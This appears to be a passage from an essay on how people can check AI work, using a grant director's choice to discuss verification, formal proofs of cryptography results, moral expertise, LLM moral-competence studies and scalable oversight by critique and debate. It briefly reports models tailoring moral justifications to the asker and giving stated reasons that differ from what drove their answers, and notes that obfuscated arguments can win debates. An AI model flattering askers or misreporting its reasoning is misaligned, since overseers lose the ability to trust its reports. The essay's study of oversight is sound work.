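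In Wentworth's next example, which is harder to answer, he wants the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values. He can't write down a test that only the right refrigerator would pass. Even a perfect simulation of his brain wouldn't give him one, because his long-term values aren't quite the same as what he says he values or what his choices reveal. If an AI gives him what it says is a mathematical proof that one refrigerator is the best for him, he still can't check it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right.

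Suppose one refrigerator costs £200 more than another, saves £15 a year in electricity and is quieter. Both will last ten years, so the electricity savings cover £150 of the extra cost. The more expensive one is the better choice if the buyer values the quiet at more than £5 a year. Anyone can check the arithmetic. But if a proof that he should buy it assumes he values quiet at £20 a year, and he has no idea whether he does, he can follow every step and still not know whether to accept the conclusion.

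One reader objected that complexity theory has no bearing on this. People can often describe a procedure that would solve even a very hard mathematical problem given enough time. Nobody can describe one for choosing a refrigerator by someone's long-term values, so that choice isn't a problem in the technical sense. The objection seems correct, but it makes the difficulty worse, because faster computers only help once someone can say what to calculate.

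Another reader thought people could judge fairly well whether a situation is good by their own values, and that this is much easier than bringing a good situation about. On this view, social reformers go wrong when they assume that designing a better norm is as easy as seeing what is wrong with the present one. Someone replied that people are often unsure whether moving to another country or changing jobs was a good idea. The director has even less evidence than they do, because other people live with the results of her grants.

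People can still check some value judgments by asking how much depends on the uncertain premise. If the quieter, more expensive refrigerator saved £25 a year, it would pay for itself, and the buyer wouldn't need to know how much he cared about noise. A grant that helps many families, and helps each of them a great deal, is a good choice on most views about how to weigh the number of families against the size of the benefit. When the system's choice is right only if a large benefit to one family outweighs small benefits to 50, the person checking has to judge that premise or find someone whose moral judgment they have reason to trust.

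### Tests for a particular output

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Speed: it takes a few seconds to verify a solution.
- Scale: it is possible to verify many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
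- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions by how good they are, not just to separate right from wrong.

The director's rule about cost per child does well on all of these if the only question is whether the system followed it. A request for the 20 grants that would do the most good fails the first, and probably the rest. The fourth is easy to overlook. Wentworth imagines 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, the worker who made one connector can't tell whether that connector caused the failure. Similarly, if a family gets debt advice, counselling and a new school place in the same year, its progress is weak evidence of which grant helped.

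Wei also gives examples of tasks where checking isn't easier. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking someone else's sum. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

Wei is mainly interested in training AI. Training is easier on tasks that meet the five conditions, so Wei expects AI to be much more capable at those tasks than at others. If so, the system will tend to be weakest at the parts of the director's request that she is least able to check.

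Preparation can make checking faster. A competition problem that takes an hour to solve takes seconds to mark with an answer key, and a programmer with a good set of tests doesn't have to read every line of code. The director could look up every applicant's registration and accounts before she runs the system. Somebody still has to do this preparation, however, and the value judgments in her request may not have an answer key.

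Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, draws a simpler distinction, between bounded and unbounded checks. A bounded check confirms an answer without redoing the work. Suppose an AI says that multiplying the vector (1, 1) by a certain matrix triples its length without changing its direction. A student who couldn't have found that vector can still do the multiplication and see whether the result is (3, 3). An unbounded check has no such shortcut. To decide whether a population will keep growing exponentially or level off, a student needs nearly as much skill as it would take to build the model. Osano adds that checking sometimes takes more skill, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid, and concludes that students should delegate only what they can verify.

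Many outputs contain both kinds of claim, so it makes sense to apply the distinction to each claim separately. The director's list might include these:

| Claim | Bounded check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant is a registered charity | Look it up on the register | Whether it is well run |
| These 20 have the lowest cost per child | Sort a spreadsheet | Whether all the applicants counted children in the same way |
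| A trial found that this course reduces neglect | Find the trial and read its main result | Whether the trial was sound and applies to this town |
| This project counts as early help | Compare it with the definition she approved | Cases the definition didn't foresee |
| These 20 would do the most good | None | Nearly everything |

The bounded checks are worth doing, but a list could pass all of them and still be poor. Wentworth makes a similar point about a medical paper. A reader can look for made-up data or suspicious statistics, but the paper alone may not contain enough information to show whether its result is correct.

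The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks instead how people evaluate work in a whole field. Carlsmith is writing about whether AI can take over alignment research, and distinguishes three domains:

- "Number go up": people ask whether a clear quantitative measure improved, such as how well a model predicts text.
- Normal science: people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their ideas against data or use formal methods such as mathematics.
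- Conceptual research: people can't rely on experiments or formal methods when they need an answer, so they have to think and argue. Philosophy and forecasting the distant future are examples.

Carlsmith thinks people have a strong record of evaluating normal science and a weak one in conceptual research, where disagreements are widespread and long-lasting. The distinction depends on how people can check the work, not how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but it counts as normal science here because its predictions could be tested.

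The director's request involves all three domains. Cost per child is a number, whether a parenting course reduces neglect is a question for normal science, and whether many small benefits outweigh a few large ones is a conceptual question. If the system's recommendation depends mainly on the conceptual question, she should be less confident in her review of it, even if every figure is correct.

Carlsmith also points out that people rarely judge an output in isolation. Most readers of a textbook on string theory can't check its claims, so they rely on its authors' reputations and on peer review. A detailed and consistent alibi is good evidence from an ordinary suspect, who would struggle to invent one, but poor evidence from a superintelligence. So the same list of grants, with the same reasons, can deserve more or less trust depending on what the director knows about the system that made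 it.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to check

In mathematics, a principal can sometimes demand a complete witness, such as a proof written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The author writes every step in a formal language, and Lean checks that each one follows from what came before by fixed rules. A reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to follow the argument or trust its author. Osano lists research-level argument among the tasks with no bounded check, but Lean provides a bounded check of whether the steps are valid.

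Checking proofs in Lean can save experts a lot of work. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a researcher in Shanghai, announced a quantum algorithm that threatened lattice-based cryptography, which protects data using hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. According to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*, it took eight days to find an error in the paper. Lean would have rejected a proof with an invalid step before it caused concern.

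Someone still has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement too. The programmer also needed to prove that the output contains the same items as the input. Symbolic Software (2026) reports finding three bugs in libcrux, a cryptographic library whose developers had formally verified its code. Two were in the specification, the mathematical statement of what the code was supposed to do, so a proof that the code matched it could not reveal them.

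Writing a good specification can also take a lot of work. Wentworth considers hiring a contractor to write part of an app and using formal verification to check the code. He thinks that stating what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code himself, even if he understood what he wanted well enough to do it. Formal verification therefore saves the most work when the statement is short and the proof is long, as with many theorems in pure mathematics.

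Even if the statement is right, people may disagree about what follows from it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by an unreleased Claude model. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to protect data from quantum computers. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published Lean proofs of the main claims. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), one researcher who had reviewed the findings said they came as a surprise "as a theoretical matter".

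The proofs didn't establish whether banks or governments should change their systems. Anthropic had shown its results to several cryptographers on 16 November. On the day of publication, the Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed the attack and found that it falls far short of breaking either standard as people use it today. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes the group as a panel of 21 independent cryptographers.

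The panel had to do more than read the theorem because the theorem is about how the number of operations in the attack grows with the size of the problem, n. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means roughly that this number grows like 2 raised to some fixed power of log n. At n = 256, the logarithm to base 2 is 8. If the fixed power is 2, the formula gives 2⁶⁴ operations. If it is 4, the formula gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, far more than the 2²⁵⁶ of a simple exponential attack. Both are quasi-polynomial and need fewer operations than the exponential attack when n is large enough, but at n = 256 only the first does.

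IT-Administrator reports that the panel found even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the real standards. The panel also looked at how the standards reach higher levels of security. The new attack gains its advantage as n increases, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add blocks instead. Someone who knew the theorem perfectly but not this detail of the standards could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

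Some people read the news differently. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi quotes the commentator Nic Carter, who expected before the full papers came out that plans would move away from lattice-based signatures. The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in the structured lattices behind both standards, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When* that a formally verified proof "does not necessarily establish the security implications attributed to it".

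An earlier attack, on the proposed signature scheme HAWK, was easier to check in practice. Anthropic announced it in July 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that people could generate fresh keys for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, and test the attack on them. Anthropic estimated that the attack cut the work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Recovering a key shows that the attack works on that version. Nobody can run the lattice attack this way. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, said such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist yet, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

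The panel expects researchers to improve the lattice attack soon. The main open question is whether improvements could ever reduce the computation needed to break the real standards, and a proof about the present algorithm can't answer it. The panel therefore recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that people can quickly replace a scheme that fails.

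## Checking a value judgment that has no answer key

Suppose the last £10,000 of the director's budget could go to either of two applicants. One would give debt advice to 50 families and save each of them about £200. The other would work intensively with one family and probably keep its two children out of care. The system recommends the debt advice, and every figure it relies on is correct. The director still has to decide whether it weighed the benefits well, which she can't check with a spreadsheet or a proof checker.

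She might look for an adviser with better moral judgment than her own, or hope that the system is one. *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (Cholbi, 2007) argues that people can't identify such an adviser, even if moral experts exist. Only non-experts need a moral expert's advice. The credentials problem is that they know too little to tell whether advice about a complicated case is correct, so they can't tell whether the person giving it is an expert.

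Cholbi also thinks that giving reliable, well-justified advice isn't enough to make someone a moral expert, because a person could give it and be indifferent to following it. Looking at how advisers behave might therefore help, though a system that only ranks grant applications has very little behaviour to look at.

### Choosing between experts as a novice

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. The credentials problem is a special case of this older question. He considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. He defines experts partly by how many true beliefs they have about their subject, so using his list in ethics assumes that some moral answers are better than others.

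If the director can assess an argument's premises and see that they support its conclusion, she has a direct reason to believe it. When she can't, Goldman thinks she can still learn from the debate, because an expert who rebuts every point probably knows more than one who never manages to. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Language models reply quickly and smoothly about nearly everything, and the philosopher Seth Lazar says in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that they can easily produce ad hoc justifications for any side of a problem. So the director can learn very little about an AI adviser from the number of rebuttals, though she can still assess any premise she understands.

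Agreement is useful only if the advisers are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this using Bayes' rule. Say the director thinks there is a 50% chance that debt advice is the better grant. Her first adviser would recommend it 80% of the time if it is better and 40% of the time if it isn't. The recommendation doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1, so she should be 67% confident. If a second adviser is just as reliable and reaches the same view independently, their agreement doubles the odds again, to 4:1, or 80%. But suppose the second adviser would agree with the first 90% of the time whether the first was right or wrong. Their agreement then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so she should remain 67% confident. Goldman calls this adviser a "non-discriminating reflector".

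Ten copies of one model will mostly agree with each other whether or not they are right, so their agreement adds little evidence. Models from different companies may be more independent, though they learn from much of the same text. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study of seven models on over 10,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the writer in 86.9%. Those are old models, but the result suggests that different models don't automatically agree. The models' combined judgments came close to the human consensus, which is some evidence that combining them helps, if the consensus was right.

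Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have learned what those experts consider fundamental. In ethics, someone still has to identify the established experts. An AI system's nearest equivalent to a credential is its benchmark score, which depends on someone's decision about what counts as a good answer. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Most compared the models' answers with a supposed ground truth, although many philosophers think reasonable people can disagree about such moral questions.

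Evidence about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a review of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies funded. An AI adviser doesn't collect consulting fees, but its developer may profit if people like what it tells them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites older evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. The director can test for this by having a colleague submit the same two applications while posing as a sceptic about debt advice.

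### Why track records don't settle it

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Most people today can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If astronomers turn out to be right about many such dates, a person who knows no astronomy has good reason to trust them about the next one.

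Some of an AI adviser's claims can be checked against what happens. In five years the director could find out whether the debt advice saved families £200 each, and whether the two children stayed at home with another funder's help. But even if both forecasts turned out to be exactly right, the people who disagreed about which grant to make could still disagree, because they never disagreed about what would happen. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that we generally lack the kind of independent check on who is reliable about morality that we have for weather forecasters.

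The director could test the system on old moral controversies that people now regard as settled. It would probably do well, but its training data includes the answers, so success on those cases is weak evidence that it would judge a still-open question well.

### Whether to defer at all

Even if she could identify a reliable adviser, it isn't obvious that she should simply accept its verdicts. McGrath calls it pure moral deference when someone who already knows the relevant facts adopts a moral view on another person's word. It is normal to trust a vet on whether an animal is in pain. But most people find it odd if someone who knows all about how farms treat animals believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so, even if the friend is usually right.

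Alison Hills explains this by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. The friend's word might be enough for knowledge. Understanding also requires grasping why eating meat is wrong, which includes being able to explain it in one's own words and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. Hills thinks understanding matters because we should act for the reasons that make an action right. One objection is that this puts the person being advised ahead of everyone else. If a system judged better than the director, the families would be better off if she followed it, whether or not she understood why.

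I think the director still needs reasons despite this objection, because she has to establish that the system does judge better. If she understands why the debt advice won, she can notice when the same reasoning goes wrong in another case and can defend the grant to her trustees. *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* also gives autonomy and democracy as reasons not to defer to philosophers, and both seem to apply to AI advisers too. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a role that fits these reasons better, in which a system challenges people's assumptions and prompts them to reflect, but leaves the verdict to them.

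### What a person can check without moral expertise

Cholbi's argument works best if everyone is either a moral expert or a complete novice. Goldman notes that people can be experts to different degrees. The director may have good judgment about ordinary grants and still be unsure about this one. She can check whether the system judges ordinary grants well and, if it does, trust it somewhat more on the hard one. How much more depends on how similar the hard grant is to the ordinary ones. A system could judge a hundred ordinary grants well and still have poor judgment about when a large benefit to a few people outweighs small benefits to many.

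It may also take less skill to recognise a good moral reason than to think of one. Suppose someone points out that the debt charity only sees clients on weekday mornings, so parents who can't leave work will miss out. The director might never have thought of this, but she can see at once why it matters. The reason is somewhat like a witness in mathematics, which is harder to find than to check.

Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that people need to know moral theory to give expert moral counsel. If that is right, a layperson might follow the advice without being able to assess the theory behind it. Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* places less weight on theory. Clinical ethicists agree, for example, that patients who are capable of deciding may refuse all treatment, and the paper doesn't treat the ethicists' competence as depending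 on which theory explains this. I suspect laypeople can often see that a consideration matters but are much less reliable at judging how much it matters. The director could recognise five good reasons to fund the debt advice and still be wrong to fund it, because she gave those reasons too much weight.

People can catch other errors without moral expertise. If the system recommends the debt advice on Monday and the intensive work on Tuesday, and nothing else has changed, either one answer is wrong or the choice is too close for the recommendation to mean much. Many moral disputes also depend on facts. The Harvard department says that uncertainty about what to do for a patient often comes from uncertainty about whether the patient is in pain or able to make decisions. Here, the director could ask a social worker how likely the two children are to go into care without help. These checks can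 catch a bad judgment, but a system could pass all of them and still be consistently wrong.

### Moral performance and moral competence

We usually assume that a friend who gives sensible moral advice understands why it is sensible. That assumption is riskier with a language model, because it has learned from a vast amount of text in which people discuss moral questions. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Julia Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) therefore distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

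The distinction matters in practice because nobody can test a system on every case it will handle. The paper argues that proof of competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale, according to UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. A system that ranks patients for organ transplants will eventually have to rank a patient unlike any in its tests. If it has been responding to the right considerations, there is more reason to expect a good answer.

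Haas and colleagues describe three challenges. The first is the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The paper's remedy is to write new questions on which a model's obvious guess would be wrong, such as one involving artificial insemination and a very unusual set of family relationships.

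The second challenge, moral multidimensionality, is that many considerations can affect an answer, and their importance depends on context. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party. It makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. A good test would therefore run the same scenario many times, changing details that should affect the answer and details that shouldn't.

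The wording should vary as well. Haas and colleagues mention models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

The third challenge is pluralism. May describes it as variation in moral norms between cultures and areas of life, while *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* emphasises that one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. The variation May describes raises the problem of which standard to use, and a clever test can't solve it. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. A director has an easier task, since her foundation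 has stated purposes and trustees who can interpret them.

All these tests infer competence from patterns of answers, so a good enough imitation would pass. But someone who only needs good grants has less reason to care whether the competence is real or imitated as the imitation gets better at responding to the right details in unfamiliar cases.

### Finding the facts that matter

In real applications, the morally important facts aren't pointed out in advance. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes a difference. In the first experiment, six language models and a group of laypeople answered 12 short moral dilemmas from published research. Each had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Then 590 raters compared pairs of answers without being told who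 wrote them.

No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any of the five tasks. At identifying relevant features, GPT-4o's score was equivalent to beating the human answer about 58% of the time. The comparison was fairly demanding because the researchers had chosen the best of several human answers to each dilemma.

The second experiment used 12 new stories that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones and left out the morally loaded language. 586 raters compared the answers. Three of the six models did significantly worse than laypeople at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score was equivalent to winning about 41% of comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Flash's to 45% and DeepSeek's to 47%. The models did about as well as laypeople at giving reasons and reaching conclusions.

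The experiment can't show how much of the reversal came from burying the facts, because the stories were also new and the models may have seen the published dilemmas during training.

Kilov and colleagues also included answers from professional philosophers, and raters didn't prefer them to the laypeople's answers on any task. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help much with everyday dilemmas. Or perhaps the philosophers' answers were better and the raters couldn't tell, as the credentials problem would predict.

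The models in these experiments are now very old, and two newer papers are more favourable. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 cases, with and without distractions, to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The distractions were irrelevant details, unrelated emotional stories or the record of an unrelated chat. The researchers compared the relevant features a model listed for the two versions of a case, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while a model's lists for two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69.

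This method is useful because nobody has to decide which list is right. The paper compares using another AI model as the judge to "having the students mark each other's homework". But the method tests only stability, so a model that listed "honesty, fairness and harm" for every case would get a perfect score. The paper therefore recommends checking the quality of some answers too.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers listed the criteria a good analysis of each dilemma should meet. Leading models had scored only about 60–75%. Zhu and Lazar pointed out that the philosophers wrote criteria while the models wrote essays, and nobody puts every relevant consideration into an essay. When they asked three leading models to write criteria too, the models covered 83.6–89.0% of what the philosophers had included. Zhu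 and Lazar also judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. Rewriting these criteria raised the average score of the models' original essays from 70.9 to 89.3.

However, AI models did the rewriting and the scoring, so the homework problem applies here too. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, covered 86.2% of the philosophers' criteria, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so I think the test mostly measures whether a model can list the usual considerations. Zhu and Lazar accept that models could still fail in messier settings, and that their results don't show whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons. The director can probably rely on a current model to mention most of what matters about her two applicants, but there is much less evidence that it will weigh those things well.

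Lazar thinks picking out the relevant features of a written case now looks basically solved, and coherence across cases is the harder problem. To test coherence, his group wrote sets of seven statements, each describing a clearly better option than the last, and asked models to choose between each one and an unrelated alternative. The better the option, the more often a coherent model should choose it. The best models scored between 70% and 80%. This test is useful for value judgments because people can agree that saving families £400 is better than saving them £200 even if they disagree about how either compares with keeping two children at home.

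### Why a high rating is not a check

People often like AI moral advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. They gave the model one of his replies as an example to make the styles similar. The 187 participants included laypeople, business students and an expert panel of academics and clergy. They rated the two sources about equally useful and, when they had to choose, preferred the AI's advice 57% of the time. The expert panel chose it 55.5% of the time, but the panel was too small for this to show a real preference.

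In a second study of 642 people, 72.6% of those who hadn't seen any advice said they would prefer a human adviser. Among people who saw both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were shown, and 46.3% did when they weren't.

This is reasonable evidence that people find the advice useful. The director can't tell from it whether the advice is right, because the raters had no correct answer to compare it with. If most of them give too little weight to large benefits for a few people, a system with the same fault will get good ratings. Meincke and colleagues note that laypeople might miss subtle flaws in a model's reasoning. Their expert panel partly addresses this, though Cholbi could ask how anyone knew which experts to choose.

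Ratings also respond to things unrelated to the quality of the advice. *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who wrote them. Lazar says that length and style often sway raters too. Even a perfect rating system would give the director only an average over other people's dilemmas, but she needs to judge the advice about this grant.

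### Humans as the source of information about human values

Some people think the question of who should check has a simpler answer. Sophie Bridgers, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, and her colleagues have argued that humans are by definition the source of information about human values, because something is a human value only if people hold it. If nobody would endorse an AI system's action even under the best conditions for thinking about it, the action isn't in line with human values, however clever the system is.

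Bridgers and colleagues originally wrote that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about questions of value. A reader objected that people give different answers in different contexts, and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. The reader also thought that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system that a good enough AI could predict, so the committee wouldn't need to meet if the prediction were accurate. Bridgers and colleagues conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word, but asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate without some human input.

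I agree that somebody has to ask the trustees at some point, because a system's claim to know what they would say is a claim about them. Once the system has predicted their answers well many times, people could ask them less often, though Bridgers and colleagues point out that people's values change.

The argument establishes less about the director's own check. Even if people are the source of information about human values, a particular person may not be good at reporting them after ten hours of reading. Wentworth's refrigerator buyer, for example, is the source of information about his own long-term values but still can't say what they are. Nobody has observed "the best conditions", so this standard has the same difficulty as informed preferences. It also doesn't settle whose values should count when the families and the trustees disagree. If the question is what is right rather than what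 people value, everyone could endorse a grant and be mistaken.

### Testing a value judgment

The director can't prove that the debt advice is the better grant, but she can test the system's judgment in several ways. She should start by writing down her own verdict and reasons before she reads the system's. Otherwise its explanation may persuade her that she agreed all along. Even a tentative note, such as "probably the family, because care does such lasting harm", lets her see later exactly where she and the system differ and whether its answer deals with her reason. If they agree, this is better evidence than if she had agreed after reading its answer, though they may both be making the same mistake.

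She can then change the applications and run the system again, several times for each version in case its answers vary by chance.

| Change to the applications | What should happen to the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the two applicants | Nothing |
| Rewrite the weaker application in more polished prose, with the same facts | Nothing |
| Tell the system that the director favours the intensive work | Nothing, unless her view is meant to count |
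| Cut the saving from £200 per family to £20 | The case for debt advice should get much weaker |
| Say that the children would stay at home without the grant | The case for the intensive work should get much weaker |

The last two rows matter as much as the others, since a system that always chose the service with the lower cost per person would pass the first three. A recommendation can weaken without changing, so it helps to ask for a score or to try larger changes. If the recommendation changes when it shouldn't, the director has found a fault without knowing which grant is better.

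Next, she can ask the system which fact would reverse its recommendation. Suppose it says it would choose the intensive work if fewer than 30 of the 50 families completed the debt advice, because the total saving would then fall below £6,000. She should change the number to 25 and see whether the recommendation reverses, because a model's stated reasons aren't always the ones that produced its answer. If it does, she knows which fact to look up, and the charity's records may show that only half of its clients usually finish.

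The system's answer might instead be that no plausible fact would change its judgment. That judgment may then depend on a premise about value, for example that helping 50 families is always better than helping one. The director can test this premise on other cases. If she would reject it when the 50 families saved £2 each, the premise is too simple, and the judgment needs a better reason.

Finally, she should consult people who are likely to disagree, and ask for their views before showing them the system's answer. Goldman's point about independence applies to people too, so asking three colleagues who trained together may add little to asking one of them. A parent who has been in debt and a social worker who has placed children in care would probably notice different things. If they disagree about how many families will complete the advice, she can look for better evidence. If they agree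 about the facts but still disagree about the grant, more research is unlikely to settle it, and she should take the choice to her trustees as a question about what the foundation values.

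## Using AI to help with the checking

The director could test one hard choice between two applicants in an afternoon, but she can't do that for every choice among 200 applications. She might use a second AI system to do some of the checking. Researchers call this scalable oversight, and it is meant to let people supervise AI work that requires more knowledge than they have or is more than they can read. Voudouris and colleagues describe the challenge as amplifying human judgment so that it stays reliable on work people couldn't evaluate unaided. The director still has to judge something herself, because if the second system only rates the list as good, she has two recommendations and no better way to know whether to believe them.

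### Critique, splitting and debate

The simplest kind of help is critique. A second system reads the list and the applications and points out specific flaws, for example that one charity counted the same 300 children in two programmes. The director can confirm this by looking at two pages. She needs to know enough to recognise the flaw, but that usually takes less knowledge than finding it. She still has to decide how much the flaw matters. If the critic finds nothing, she learns little unless she knows how often it misses flaws. A critic can also raise too many objections. Looking into 60 of them at ten minutes each would take all ten hours she had set aside for reading the 20 applications.

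Someone also has to act on the criticism. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents' reviews of their own work raised many of the problems that the papers' human authors later raised. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing work, and the human authors rejected both papers the agents wrote.

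The director could also split the question into parts. Whether debt advice is the better use of her last £10,000 depends on how many families will finish it, how much each will save, how likely the two children are to go into care without help, and how much it matters to prevent that. She could give each part to a separate system and check the short answers. If a part is still too hard, the system can split it again, until each piece is small enough for her to judge.

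She then has to know whether the parts cover the original question. If nobody asks whether the council would pay for the intensive work anyway, every answer could be right and the conclusion wrong. Errors also add up. If a conclusion needs ten answers, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. Splitting the question doesn't help much with its last part, because she still has to weigh the facts once she has them.

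In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Developers can train the systems on the verdicts. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

Debate can save the judge work by narrowing the dispute. Suppose one system says that the 1,024 items in a charity's accounts add up to £480,000, and the other says they don't. The first has to give a subtotal for each half of the accounts, and the second picks the half it thinks is wrong. They do the same with that half, and after ten rounds only one item is left, which the judge can look up. If the total is false, at least one subtotal in every round must be false, so an honest opponent who knows the accounts can always follow the error down to a single item.

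*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the original theoretical result, that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE with a judge who can only do quick checks. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It contains all of NP and probably much more. A question like "can White force a win from here?" shows how debate gets beyond NP. No single game is a witness for "yes", because White needs an answer to everything Black might do. But two debaters can play the game out in front of the judge, and if both play perfectly, the judge only has to see who won to know the right answer.

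Real debaters don't play perfectly. One of them could give a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and they are still working on rules that would stop it from winning. The accounts example also relies on the judge being able to look up the last item. A debate about the two grants might narrow to whether keeping two children out of care matters more than saving 50 families £200 each. It would help the director to know exactly what the dispute was about, but she would have nowhere to look up the answer.

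### Experiments with human judges

In experiments up to 2024, debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. More recent experiments have looked at people who start with strong or mistaken beliefs, as many real judges do.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge whether factual claims about it were true. In 448 sessions, the judge questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers. In another 448, the judge questioned a single adviser assigned to argue for the true answer half the time. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with a single adviser.

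In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found something similar with stronger debaters and less familiar topics. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

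This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but there were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time. A director who relied on a judge like this would still be wrong in about 42% of cases. She could do better by listening only to confident judges. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts that people gave with at least 85% confidence, 75% were correct, but that was only 28% of the verdicts. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate together afterwards did not improve accuracy further. If the director wants her trustees to help judge a debate, it may be better to collect their votes before they talk.

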